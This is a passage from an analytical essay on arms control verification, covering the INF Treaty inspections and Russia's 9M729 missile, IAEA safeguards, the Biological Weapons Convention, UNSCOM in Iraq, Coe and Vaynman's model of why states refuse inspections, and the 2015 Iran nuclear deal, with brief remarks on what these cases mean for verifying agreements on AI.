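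The American X-ray scanner at Votkinsk, CargoScan, caused a dispute in March 1990. Soviet officials had concerns about its safety and operating procedures, and they took three missiles out of the compound without letting the Americans scan them. The inspectors photographed the first railcar, had its canister opened and examined the other two by hand. The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister. A joint team of experts spent five days at the plant, agreed on changes that kept the scanner effective, and had it running by the end of the month. This is roughly what the managerial view would predict, though a government trying to move three illegal missiles would also have had reason to raise safety concerns.

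For sites away from the factory, experts built a detector that distinguished the SS-20 from the SS-25 by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite this as an example of a measurement that experts on both sides could check against an objective standard.

These methods nevertheless missed 72 SS-23 missiles. The Soviet Union had transferred 24 each to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany about two years before it signed the treaty, and it left them off its list. American inspectors visited Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia in 1988, but the missiles by then belonged to the host countries. Washington learned of them only in 1990, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). The Soviet Union had declared and destroyed 239 SS-23s,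 so the undeclared missiles were almost a quarter of the total. Moscow argued that it had broken no rule, because the transfers came before signature and the three countries were not parties. The United States accused it of negotiating in bad faith. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), the discovery raised doubts about how well American satellites could find undeclared missiles.

Inspections ended in May 2001, on schedule. The ban itself had no end date, and from then on each side relied on its own intelligence. Russia probably began developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, a few years later. The Congressional Research Service gives the sequence:

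| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Russia begins flight tests |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration briefs Congress on its concerns |
| May 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
| January 2014 | The United States tells its NATO allies |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile |
| August 2019 | The treaty ends |

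Part of the delay came from a gap in the rules. The treaty let the parties test ship- and air-launched missiles from land if they used a fixed launcher built only for testing. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher at distances well over 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a naval missile. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at less than 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a short-range one. American analysts had to establish that both sets of flights used the same missile. If the treaty had banned all long-range cruise missile tests from land, the first long flight would have been a violation in itself.

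Some members of Congress suspected that politics had caused the rest of the delay. Two senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet to avoid endangering New START, which the Senate approved in December 2010. The administration said it had not known until later in the test series that the missile was ground-launched. Both explanations could be true, and the public record doesn't settle the question.

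Longer inspections might not have helped much. The Novator design bureau developed the 9M729, but the Americans at Votkinsk had monitored the gate of a ballistic missile plant, and the other inspectors could visit only declared sites. National technical means found the missile anyway. The United States had serious concerns roughly five years before Russia deployed it, so Baker tentatively judges American monitoring adequate. In 1987 Nitze had described the standard to the public as detecting a significant violation in time to respond. The detection met that standard, but the response is harder to defend.

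Russia denied violating the treaty. It did not admit that the 9M729 existed until Washington published the missile's name in 2017, and then said its range was under 480 kilometres. Its most serious counter-accusation was that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russian diplomats reportedly offered to demonstrate the 9M729 if the United States would do the same with the launchers. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the missile, and two weeks later gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty.

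Russia has since fired the 9M729 at Ukraine dozens of times. Ukrainian prosecutors say that one flew more than 1,200 kilometres in October 2025, and outside experts identified the missile from photographs of debris, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*. If the prosecutors are right, the missile can fly more than twice as far as Russia said.

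### Accounting for plutonium and uranium

Under IAEA safeguards, every non-nuclear-weapon member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare its civilian nuclear facilities and keep accounts of the uranium and plutonium in them. Inspectors check the accounts by counting containers, weighing some, and sending samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the material since the last count.

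The agency measures success by whether it would notice the loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of what a state needs for one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Critics say a competent designer could build a bomb with an eighth to a half of these amounts.

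A timeliness goal is how quickly the agency should notice that nuclear material has been diverted, based on how long a state would need to turn that material into a weapon. The goal is one month for ready-to-use plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months if the state would first have to extract it from spent reactor fuel, and twelve months for uranium that the state would still have to enrich. These goals are the safeguards version of the response window. Critics think some are out of date because modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster than the machines that existed when the agency set the goals.

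Inspectors can't measure everything, so they sample. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 1 kilogram of plutonium in each, and a state empties eight of them. An inspector who checks 50 cans at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty can, which is the agency's usual standard for its most sensitive material. If the state takes 100 grams from each of 80 cans instead, a rough check might miss the difference, but precise measurements of five cans would detect it more than 90 per cent of the time. Inspectors therefore combine quick checks of many containers with careful measurements of a few. If the critics are right and 4 kilograms is enough for a bomb, the state has to empty only four cans, and the inspector has to check about 88 cans to have the same chance of finding an empty one.

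Accounting works less well where material flows through pipes and tanks. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel and its measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the significant quantity. At such plants the agency also uses cameras and checks that the building matches its declared design and has no hidden pipes.

Baker finds no known case in which a state tried to remove a significant quantity from a facility under these full safeguards. Iraq came closest. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel between inspections, but the Gulf War stopped the work before Iraq had extracted any.

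### Iraq and the undeclared sites

Iraq's larger programme used no declared material. IAEA inspectors visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and confirmed that the reactor fuel was there. In other buildings at the centre, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium, and the government was building enrichment plants elsewhere. Outsiders learned how far Iraq had got only after it lost the 1991 war and the UN Security Council forced it to admit inspectors with much wider powers.

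The agency had done what its agreement with Iraq required. The agreement followed a standard text from the early 1970s, which was designed for verifying declared material. Some experts think the negotiators of that text expected national intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plants, though Baker notes that these experts offer little evidence.

In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign on top of its existing agreement. The state must then report on related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as manufacturing centrifuges, and on uranium mines and closed facilities. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country, but if the state says it cannot provide access, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them another way.

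**Environmental sampling** made the wider access more useful. Plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium release microscopic particles that settle on walls, machines and clothes. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in single particles to see how far the uranium was enriched. Similar analysis in 1992 revealed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The results can be misleading, however. Inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran in 2003, but most turned out to have arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. A state can also scrub or demolish a building before inspectors arrive, and inspectors still need to know which building to test.

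That information has usually come from outside the agency:

| State | What it hid | How others found out |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Uranium enrichment | Inspections after its defeat in 1991 |
| North Korea | Plutonium separation | IAEA measurements in 1992 |
| Iran | An enrichment plant at Natanz | An opposition group announced it in 2002 |
| Libya | Purchases of centrifuges | Western intelligence, and Libya's own admission in 2003 |
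| Syria | A probable reactor | Foreign intelligence, before Israel bombed it in 2007 |

None of these states had an Additional Protocol in force when it hid the work, so the table is better evidence about the old system than about the new one. Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that pursued a weapons programme while applying a protocol. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites there, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. By the end of 2025, 144 states had protocols in force. The agency is slow to conclude that any of them has no undeclared nuclear activity. For 2021, it was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol.

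A challenge inspection goes further because one party can demand to see almost any location it suspects. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes this right, but no member has ever used it. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari say in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that such rights have historically gone unused when a great power backs the suspect. An accuser must also be willing to risk finding nothing. The IAEA had a similar power before the protocol existed, and in 1993 it asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency learned a good deal from the refusal, but its inspectors did not get access to the sites.

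### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no comparable system for checking compliance. Parties can consult one another about a suspicion or complain to the Security Council. Since 1986 they have also agreed to exchange annual reports on their laboratories and vaccine plants, though many don't send one and nobody checks those that arrive.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its formal records. Around the time it ratified the convention, it was expanding its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that supposedly made civilian medicines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated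 meat. American officials suspected a leak, but they had no right to send inspectors, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow privately, and their experts toured several sites in 1991. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme. The Soviet Union had therefore violated the convention the whole time it was a member, and outsiders took about fourteen years to get solid evidence. An exchange of visits in the 1990s broke down before Russia had opened its military laboratories.

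Iraq's hidden nuclear programme and Yeltsin's admission made governments more willing to consider inspections. In 1995 the members began negotiating a verification protocol, and by early 2001 the chairman had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities and accept visits from a new inspectorate, which could also have investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said no amendment could make it acceptable. It argued that inspectors would not catch cheaters but might expose American defence work and, as Wasil and colleagues note, companies' proprietary information. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the talks collapsed.

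Biological programmes are also hard to inspect. Material accounting makes little sense when a few cells can grow into a large batch within days and stocks can be destroyed just as quickly. The same fermenters, freeze-dryers and laboratories can serve both medicine and weapons. Inspectors could still look for mismatches, such as a vaccine plant with military guards and far more capacity than its sales require. Even a system that caught only some violations would have made a programme as large as the Soviet one riskier to run, though it is doubtful that it would have caught a small one.

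Russia used the remaining procedures in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. A formal meeting of the parties did not agree on a conclusion. Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation, and only China voted with it. The accusation had little credibility outside Russia, but the convention provided no neutral inspectors to examine it.

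In December 2022 the members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, whose agenda includes compliance and verification. Its mandate runs until the next review conference, due by the end of 2027. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention and pioneer an AI system to verify compliance, but he gave no details. The group's members have disagreed over whether to reopen talks on a binding protocol or start with smaller steps, such as a body to review new science. As of late 2026, the convention has no inspectorate.

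### How common checking is

Two short analyses from Uppsala University give a rough idea of how typical these cases are. Their counts are preliminary, because both came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, in which about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students worked with the university's database of agreements.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their strongest form of oversight. In some, an outside body or another party verifies compliance, while in others the parties report on themselves or only consult. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent, had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

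The count treats every agreement alike, which probably exaggerates the drop. Most Additional Protocols entered into force after 2000, and they extended verification to dozens of countries without adding a new treaty. The drop does reflect a real change between Washington and Moscow, whose 2002 treaty on nuclear weapons had no verification measures and relied on those of START I. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a moment of high vulnerability, but also that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had no other way to know whether the other side was cheating. The INF Treaty fits the second description better, since two governments that trusted each other would be unlikely to keep inspectors at each other's factory gates for thirteen years.

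Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied who carries out inspections under 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. International institutions provide the inspectors for 47.4 per cent of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties but only 4.9 per cent in bilateral ones, where the parties inspect each other 95 per cent of the time. Nearly 200 states could not easily organise inspections of one another, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as hostile propaganda. Institutions also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

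All ten clauses that protect national technical means from interference and all seven bans on concealment are in bilateral treaties. The sample has so few mechanisms that 4.9 per cent is at most four cases. Many of the bilateral treaties are between Washington and Moscow, so the bilateral figures may largely reflect how those two rivals dealt with each other.

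## Why governments refuse to be inspected

Governments usually refuse the kind of access that Moscow gave inspectors at Votkinsk, who lived beside the factory gate and counted missiles. A government may refuse because it plans to cheat, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that even a state that intends to comply may keep inspectors out, because inspectors also learn things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race. They argue that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why agreements are rare, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

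### A deal without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman model two states that are dividing something they both want, worth 1 point in each period. State B may arm. State A watches B, and in each period it either offers B a share or acts against it, by attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces. In a deal, A offers B a larger share for as long as it does not catch B arming. With the notation slightly simplified, a deal without inspectors can hold if and only if

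δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

- δ is the value each state puts on the next period relative to this one.
- λ is the chance that one period's effort to arm succeeds.
- τ is the chance that A, using only its own satellites and spies, detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- k is what the effort costs B.
- W is what B's position is worth once it has armed, and V is what B gets if the deal collapses before then.
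- S is the surplus, meaning everything the two states have to divide minus what they would get without a deal.

The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, and the left side is the reward B expects to lose. A withdraws the reward if it detects B's effort in progress or if the effort succeeds, which A cannot miss.

Suppose each state values the next period at 90 per cent of this one, so the whole stream is worth 10 points. Without a deal, A gets 6, B gets 3, and they waste 1 on arms or fighting, so S is 1. Each attempt to arm uses up 0.2 of B's points and has a one-in-ten chance of raising its position to 8. B's expected gain from cheating is 0.9 × 0.1 × (8 − 3) − 0.2, or 0.25. Its expected loss is 0.09 + 0.81τ, where τ is the chance that A detects an unfinished attempt. The loss reaches 0.25 when τ is about 0.2, so a deal can hold if A detects one unfinished attempt in five, but not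 if it detects one in ten. One in five is enough because B needs ten attempts on average to arm, and A would usually catch it before it succeeded.

### When opening up costs too much

If A detects only one in ten of B's attempts to cheat, B can admit inspectors, who might raise the odds to one in two. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned nothing else of value, some level of imperfect inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

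But inspectors may also see where B is weak, which would make attacking or outbuilding B more attractive to A. A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that inspectors must be likely enough to catch B. The security requirement is that A must gain at least as much from keeping the deal as from exploiting what its inspectors have learned, and B must gain at least as much as it would by expelling them and starting to arm. Expelling them and arming is worth about 3.28 to B, which is a one-in-ten chance of 8 plus a nine-in-ten chance of 3, less the cost. The least A would accept and the least B would accept cannot add up to more than the 10 points available.

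| What inspectors learn | Conflict is worth (A, B) | Detection needed | Minimum claims of A and B | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 6, 3 | 20% | 9.28 | Yes |
| Some weaknesses | 6.5, 2.5 | 25% | 9.78 | Yes |
| Serious weaknesses | 7, 2 | 31% | 10.28 | No |

In the last row, the inspectors catch half of B's efforts, well above the 31 per cent needed, but no division of 10 points satisfies both states. B refuses to be inspected because it expects A to exploit what it learns.

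The proof that some level of inspection always works depends on the assumption that inspectors can get close to certainty if B lets them go anywhere. That is plausible for missiles but doubtful for a small germ laboratory. Coe and Vaynman also assume that A acts on what it detects, but Iklé thought governments often would not.

### Disarmament talks between the wars

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three rivalries that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though the trade-off need not have caused all of that spending.

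If this argument is right, states should limit weapons they can watch from outside. Between the wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, in the Washington Naval Treaty and its successor. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, and the British Admiralty had no real doubt about the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies could miss small excesses in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought these hardly mattered.

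Armies and air forces were harder to watch, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and conscription gave a country a reserve of trained men. Inspection could have helped, since Allied officers had supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles and both the British and the French thought the supervision had worked. France insisted on inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain refused them. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know.

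British ministers were partly worried about what inspections would reveal to France, a friendly country. Britain had promised in the 1925 Treaty of Locarno to help France against a German attack, and inspectors would have shown the French how little that promise was worth. This fits Coe and Vaynman's model only loosely, because state B in their model fears that an inspecting rival might use the information against it.

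### Iraq, 1991–2003

Iraq had less choice about inspections. In 1991, after a US-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait, UN Security Council Resolution 687 ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. According to the Arms Control Association, the resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq, which had to declare everything so that inspectors could verify it. Sanctions would continue until it complied, and the Council could authorise force. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the chemical, biological and missile work.

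Iraq accepted within three days and began cheating almost at once. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, officials decided to declare only their least modern weapons and hide production equipment and documents. Iraq also secretly destroyed many weapons it was supposed to destroy under supervision, so it had little proof when it later said they were gone. In 1992 it kept inspectors out of the agriculture ministry for three weeks, then admitted a team with no American, British or French members.

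By March 1998, UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, 38,537 filled and empty chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and the whole of Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant (UNSCOM 1998). The IAEA had shipped the last known highly enriched uranium out of the country in 1994. But for four years Iraq denied ever having had a biological weapons programme. It admitted to research in July 1995. The next month Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then handed over hundreds of thousands of pages, from which inspectors learned that it had put germs into weapons.

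American-led investigators concluded after the 2003 war that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on Gregory Koblentz's research in captured Iraqi records, argue that Saddam kept obstructing inspectors to protect himself, rather than to make Iran believe he might still have the weapons, as many analysts thought. The United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The security organisation that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors could not check either without learning how to attack him.

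Most of the blocked visits were to places of this kind. Inspectors usually got in elsewhere. The British Iraq Inquiry records more than 870 site inspections between April and early October 1997, most of them unhindered.

This explanation fits the late 1990s better than the early 1990s, when Iraq was hiding real weapons. It also leaves out what the United States offered in return. In April 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright implied that Washington would keep sanctions in place until Saddam fell, even if Iraq had disarmed. In the model, B has no reason to comply if A withholds the reward, even if inspectors would learn very little.

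In February 1998 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, negotiated special procedures for eight "presidential sites" in Iraq, and inspectors visited them that spring without incident. But neither UNSCOM nor the IAEA would declare its work finished, and Iraq suspended inspections in August and stopped routine monitoring at the end of October. It backed down in November, with American and British air strikes imminent, but did not cooperate for long. The inspectors left on 16 December, hours before three days of strikes, and stayed away for almost four years.

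*Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999) transmitted UNSCOM's account of what it still could not verify about Iraq's weapons. Iraq claimed to have lost 550 shells filled with mustard gas. One of its own documents suggested that it had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Gaps like these could mean hidden weapons or bad bookkeeping. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), American analysts came to assume that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it was hiding weapons.

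Threatened with invasion, Iraq readmitted inspectors in late 2002. UNSCOM's successor supervised the destruction of about 65 missiles, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, before it had finished its work. American searchers had found no banned weapons by that June, when Pomper and Kerr interviewed the chief inspector, Hans Blix, for *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*. They later found several thousand chemical munitions from the 1980s, but no active weapons programme.

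### Cold War negotiations

A 1951 CIA estimate had already described the trade-off that more thorough inspections would let the Soviet Union hide less but would also let its inspectors learn more American secrets. The two governments' public positions are a poor guide to how much each feared revealing its secrets. Coe and Vaynman note in their appendix that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

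Coe and Vaynman compare the 1972 SALT agreement with an American proposal that Moscow rejected in 1964, which would have frozen both sides' long-range missiles and bombers and required on-site inspections. They credit SALT's success to better satellites, which could count the launchers it limited, though not the missiles themselves. But the 1964 freeze would also have locked in an American lead, so Moscow had another reason to refuse.

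The INF talks are a better test, because the treaty included inspections. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right. Officials nicknamed the idea "Fruit Loops", because it might have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. By 1987 the Americans wanted permanent monitors at only one Soviet plant, with a scanner designed to identify the banned missile without exposing details of the permitted one.

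Soviet leaders had also changed their minds. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The political members outvoted him because they had decided that inspections would embarrass the generals without endangering the country. The weaknesses had not changed, but politicians had overruled the people who most wanted to hide them, so the case also supports an explanation based on domestic politics.

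### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. In a 2023 study of 24 weapons technologies, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe asked how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more that is unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

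Missile silos are easy to tell apart from civilian sites, and inspecting them exposes little unrelated to weapons. By the early 1970s, they looked nothing like the Soviet Union's space launch pads. Biotechnology is harder to inspect because an inspector has to go inside a plant to tell whether it is making vaccines or weapons. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the plant may also contain valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons.

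Some technologies changed over time, which gave Vaynman and Volpe 29 episodes:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970: the technology itself is little obstacle to agreement | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft: states rely on outside monitoring or tightly limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, including nuclear material: states may accept intrusive inspections of a narrow activity | 5 episodes, including biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons and recent drones: almost no agreements |

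The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations and for bombs, so inspectors must go inside, but they learn little there about tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors might steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear companies, but they did not raise wider military risks.

Vaynman and Volpe also explain the 1964 failure differently from Coe and Vaynman. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme and its missiles, so even a good photograph could not show which purpose a launcher served. Better satellites and more distinctive silos arrived at about the same time, which makes it impossible to separate their effects in this case.

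The classification is useful, but its boundaries are debatable. Vaynman and Volpe count the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence for their argument because it has no inspectors, although nearly every state has joined it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, even though the chemical industry supplies much of the modern economy. Vaynman and Volpe place chemical weapons among the technologies with few uses because only specialised military units handle them.

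### Who decides how much proof is enough

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would visit the site of a suspicious tremor to check.

Suppose there were 20 unexplained tremors a year and one of them was a test. Three random inspections would have a 15 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 35 per cent chance. With only 14 such tremors, seven inspections would have a 50 per cent chance. The right number of inspections therefore depended on how many tremors were unexplained and how much risk a government would accept, and seismologists could estimate only the number of tremors.

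The two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed that August did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

Nancy Gallagher's history of these negotiations treats the standard of proof as a political choice. Scientists can narrow the range of reasonable answers, but politicians decide how much remaining risk to tolerate, and opponents of a treaty can exploit real uncertainty. For example, a state could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions that would make this easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and what a cheater would lose if caught.

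Coe and Vaynman reply that such quarrels matter only because access is dangerous. If extra inspections were harmless, the two governments could have accepted whatever number satisfied the most suspicious people in either capital. That is a good answer to sincere doubters, but an opponent who wants no treaty at all can keep raising the standard. Their explanation also doesn't easily account for the gap between three and seven inspections a year. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would collect targets for American missiles, but it had already offered to admit some, and it is hard to see why four more visits a year would have been much more dangerous.

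### When better monitoring narrows the room for agreement

Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, thinks these two problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and makes the first government more afraid of spying. Daley is writing about the data centres where companies train AI models, and he expects better software to speed up the cycle there. A program that can find a violation in routine records can also find other secrets in them, perhaps years after the inspected state handed the records over.

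The model shows how this could happen. In the middle row of the table, inspectors detect half of B's efforts, though detecting a quarter would be enough for a deal. Software that raises detection to 80 per cent therefore adds nothing necessary for the deal. But if it also finds more of B's weaknesses and raises the value of conflict to A from 6.5 to 7, the deal is no longer possible.

Better monitoring from outside can have the opposite effect. If A's satellites improve from detecting one effort in ten to one in five, B does not need to admit inspectors. Daley cites no past agreement that failed because monitoring improved, and satellites made the 1972 limits easier to agree on. His argument is therefore a prediction about a technology that makes it unusually easy to draw inferences from data.

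Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that new tools help when the inspected state can confirm exactly what they collect. The inspecting state may therefore have to show its rival how its sensors work, which can be awkward. American experts explained the Votkinsk scanner to their Soviet counterparts in detail, but Soviet officials later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

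Daley proposes that rivals test monitoring tools together before they negotiate, measuring what each tool detects and what information it leaks. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing methods that the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty later adopted. Its work took two decades, and Daley doubts that AI negotiators can wait that long.

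## Does legal force add anything to verification?

If legal force matters in its own right, a treaty should hold better than a political commitment checked by the same inspectors. Such closely matched pairs are rare, but there are agreements in every combination of binding or non-binding and verified or unverified. In this table, "verified" means that the parties agreed on inspections or some other outside check, beyond what each could see with its own satellites and spies.

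| | Verified | Not verified |
|---|---|---|
| **Legally binding** | INF Treaty (1987): both sides destroyed their missiles, and Russia broke the ban after inspections ended | Biological Weapons Convention (1972): the Soviet Union violated it throughout<br>Moscow Treaty (2002): both sides apparently met its limit |
| **Not legally binding** | Iran deal (2015): Iran complied until after the United States left | Reciprocal nuclear cuts (1991–92): largely carried out, though Russia's share is uncertain |

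The voluntary safety commitments of AI companies belong in the bottom right cell. The unverified agreements are harder to judge than the verified ones because violations may have gone unnoticed. The Biological Weapons Convention looked like a fair success until a defector revealed violations in 1989.

### The Iran deal while both sides kept it

In late 2013 Iran had about 15,400 first-generation centrifuges installed at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, and about 8,800 of them were running. The 2015 deal let it enrich with 5,060 for ten years. For fifteen years Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent, about the level power stations use, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Iran also had to stop enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and disable the core of an unfinished reactor that could have made plutonium. In return, the United States, the European Union and the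 UN lifted most of their nuclear sanctions.

Inspectors could monitor uranium from the ore stage and watch the workshops that made centrifuge parts. If Iran refused them entry to an undeclared site, a commission of the eight participants could rule against Iran with five votes, which the Western members had. The whole process could take no more than 24 days.

The limits in the Iran nuclear deal were meant to give other governments more time to respond if Iran moved to build a bomb. *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit* (Kerr and Katzman 2018) gives the official American estimates. Before the deal, Iran needed two to three months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and afterwards it needed a year. The IAEA's head of safeguards had said in 2013 that the agency would know within a week if Iran used its declared plants for this. Other governments would then have had most of a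 year to respond instead of about two months. The IAEA later put the cost of verification at €10.4 million a year (IAEA 2025).

Iran twice went slightly over its limit on heavy water in 2016 and sent the excess abroad. Otherwise it kept to the main limits, and both the Obama and Trump administrations certified its compliance. President Trump withdrew from the deal anyway on 8 May 2018. According to Kerr and Katzman, his officials objected that sanctions relief paid for Iran's "malign activities" in the region and that the deal did not restrict its ballistic missiles. Better inspection could not have answered these objections, because they were about what the deal left out.

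Iran stayed within the limits for another year. In May 2019 Washington ended the last exemptions that let other countries buy Iranian oil, and Iran began to exceed the limits one at a time:

| Date | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the 300-kilogram stockpile limit, then enriched to about 4.5 per cent |
| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on centrifuge research |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow |
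| January 2020 | Said it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuge numbers |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20 per cent |
| February 2021 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60 per cent |

Iran announced most of these steps beforehand and the inspectors measured the results, so hardly anyone was deceived. Iran cited a clause that let a participant stop meeting its commitments if it thought the others had stopped meeting theirs. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, estimated that Iran needed one or two weeks to produce enough material for one bomb.

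Verification is designed to catch secret cheating, and here it worked. The deal failed because one party left openly and the other then openly retaliated. If legal force could have added anything, it would have done so by attaching more serious consequences to those open moves.

### Restored sanctions and lost access

The deal included an unusual enforcement device called snapback. Any participant could complain to the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto could restore the sanctions but not block them. Britain, France and Germany used snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). Six restored resolutions now oblige Iran to suspend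 all enrichment. Russia and China say the restoration has no legal effect.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaching the binding safeguards agreement it has as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel attacked Iran the next day, starting a war that the United States later joined. Iran had just declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on 13 June. The visit never took place, and Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

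That September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November. After the board passed another resolution critical of Iran that month, Iran formally terminated the Cairo arrangement (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped all field work in Iran. Field work resumed in early June with a single inspection at the Bushehr nuclear power station (IAEA 2026).

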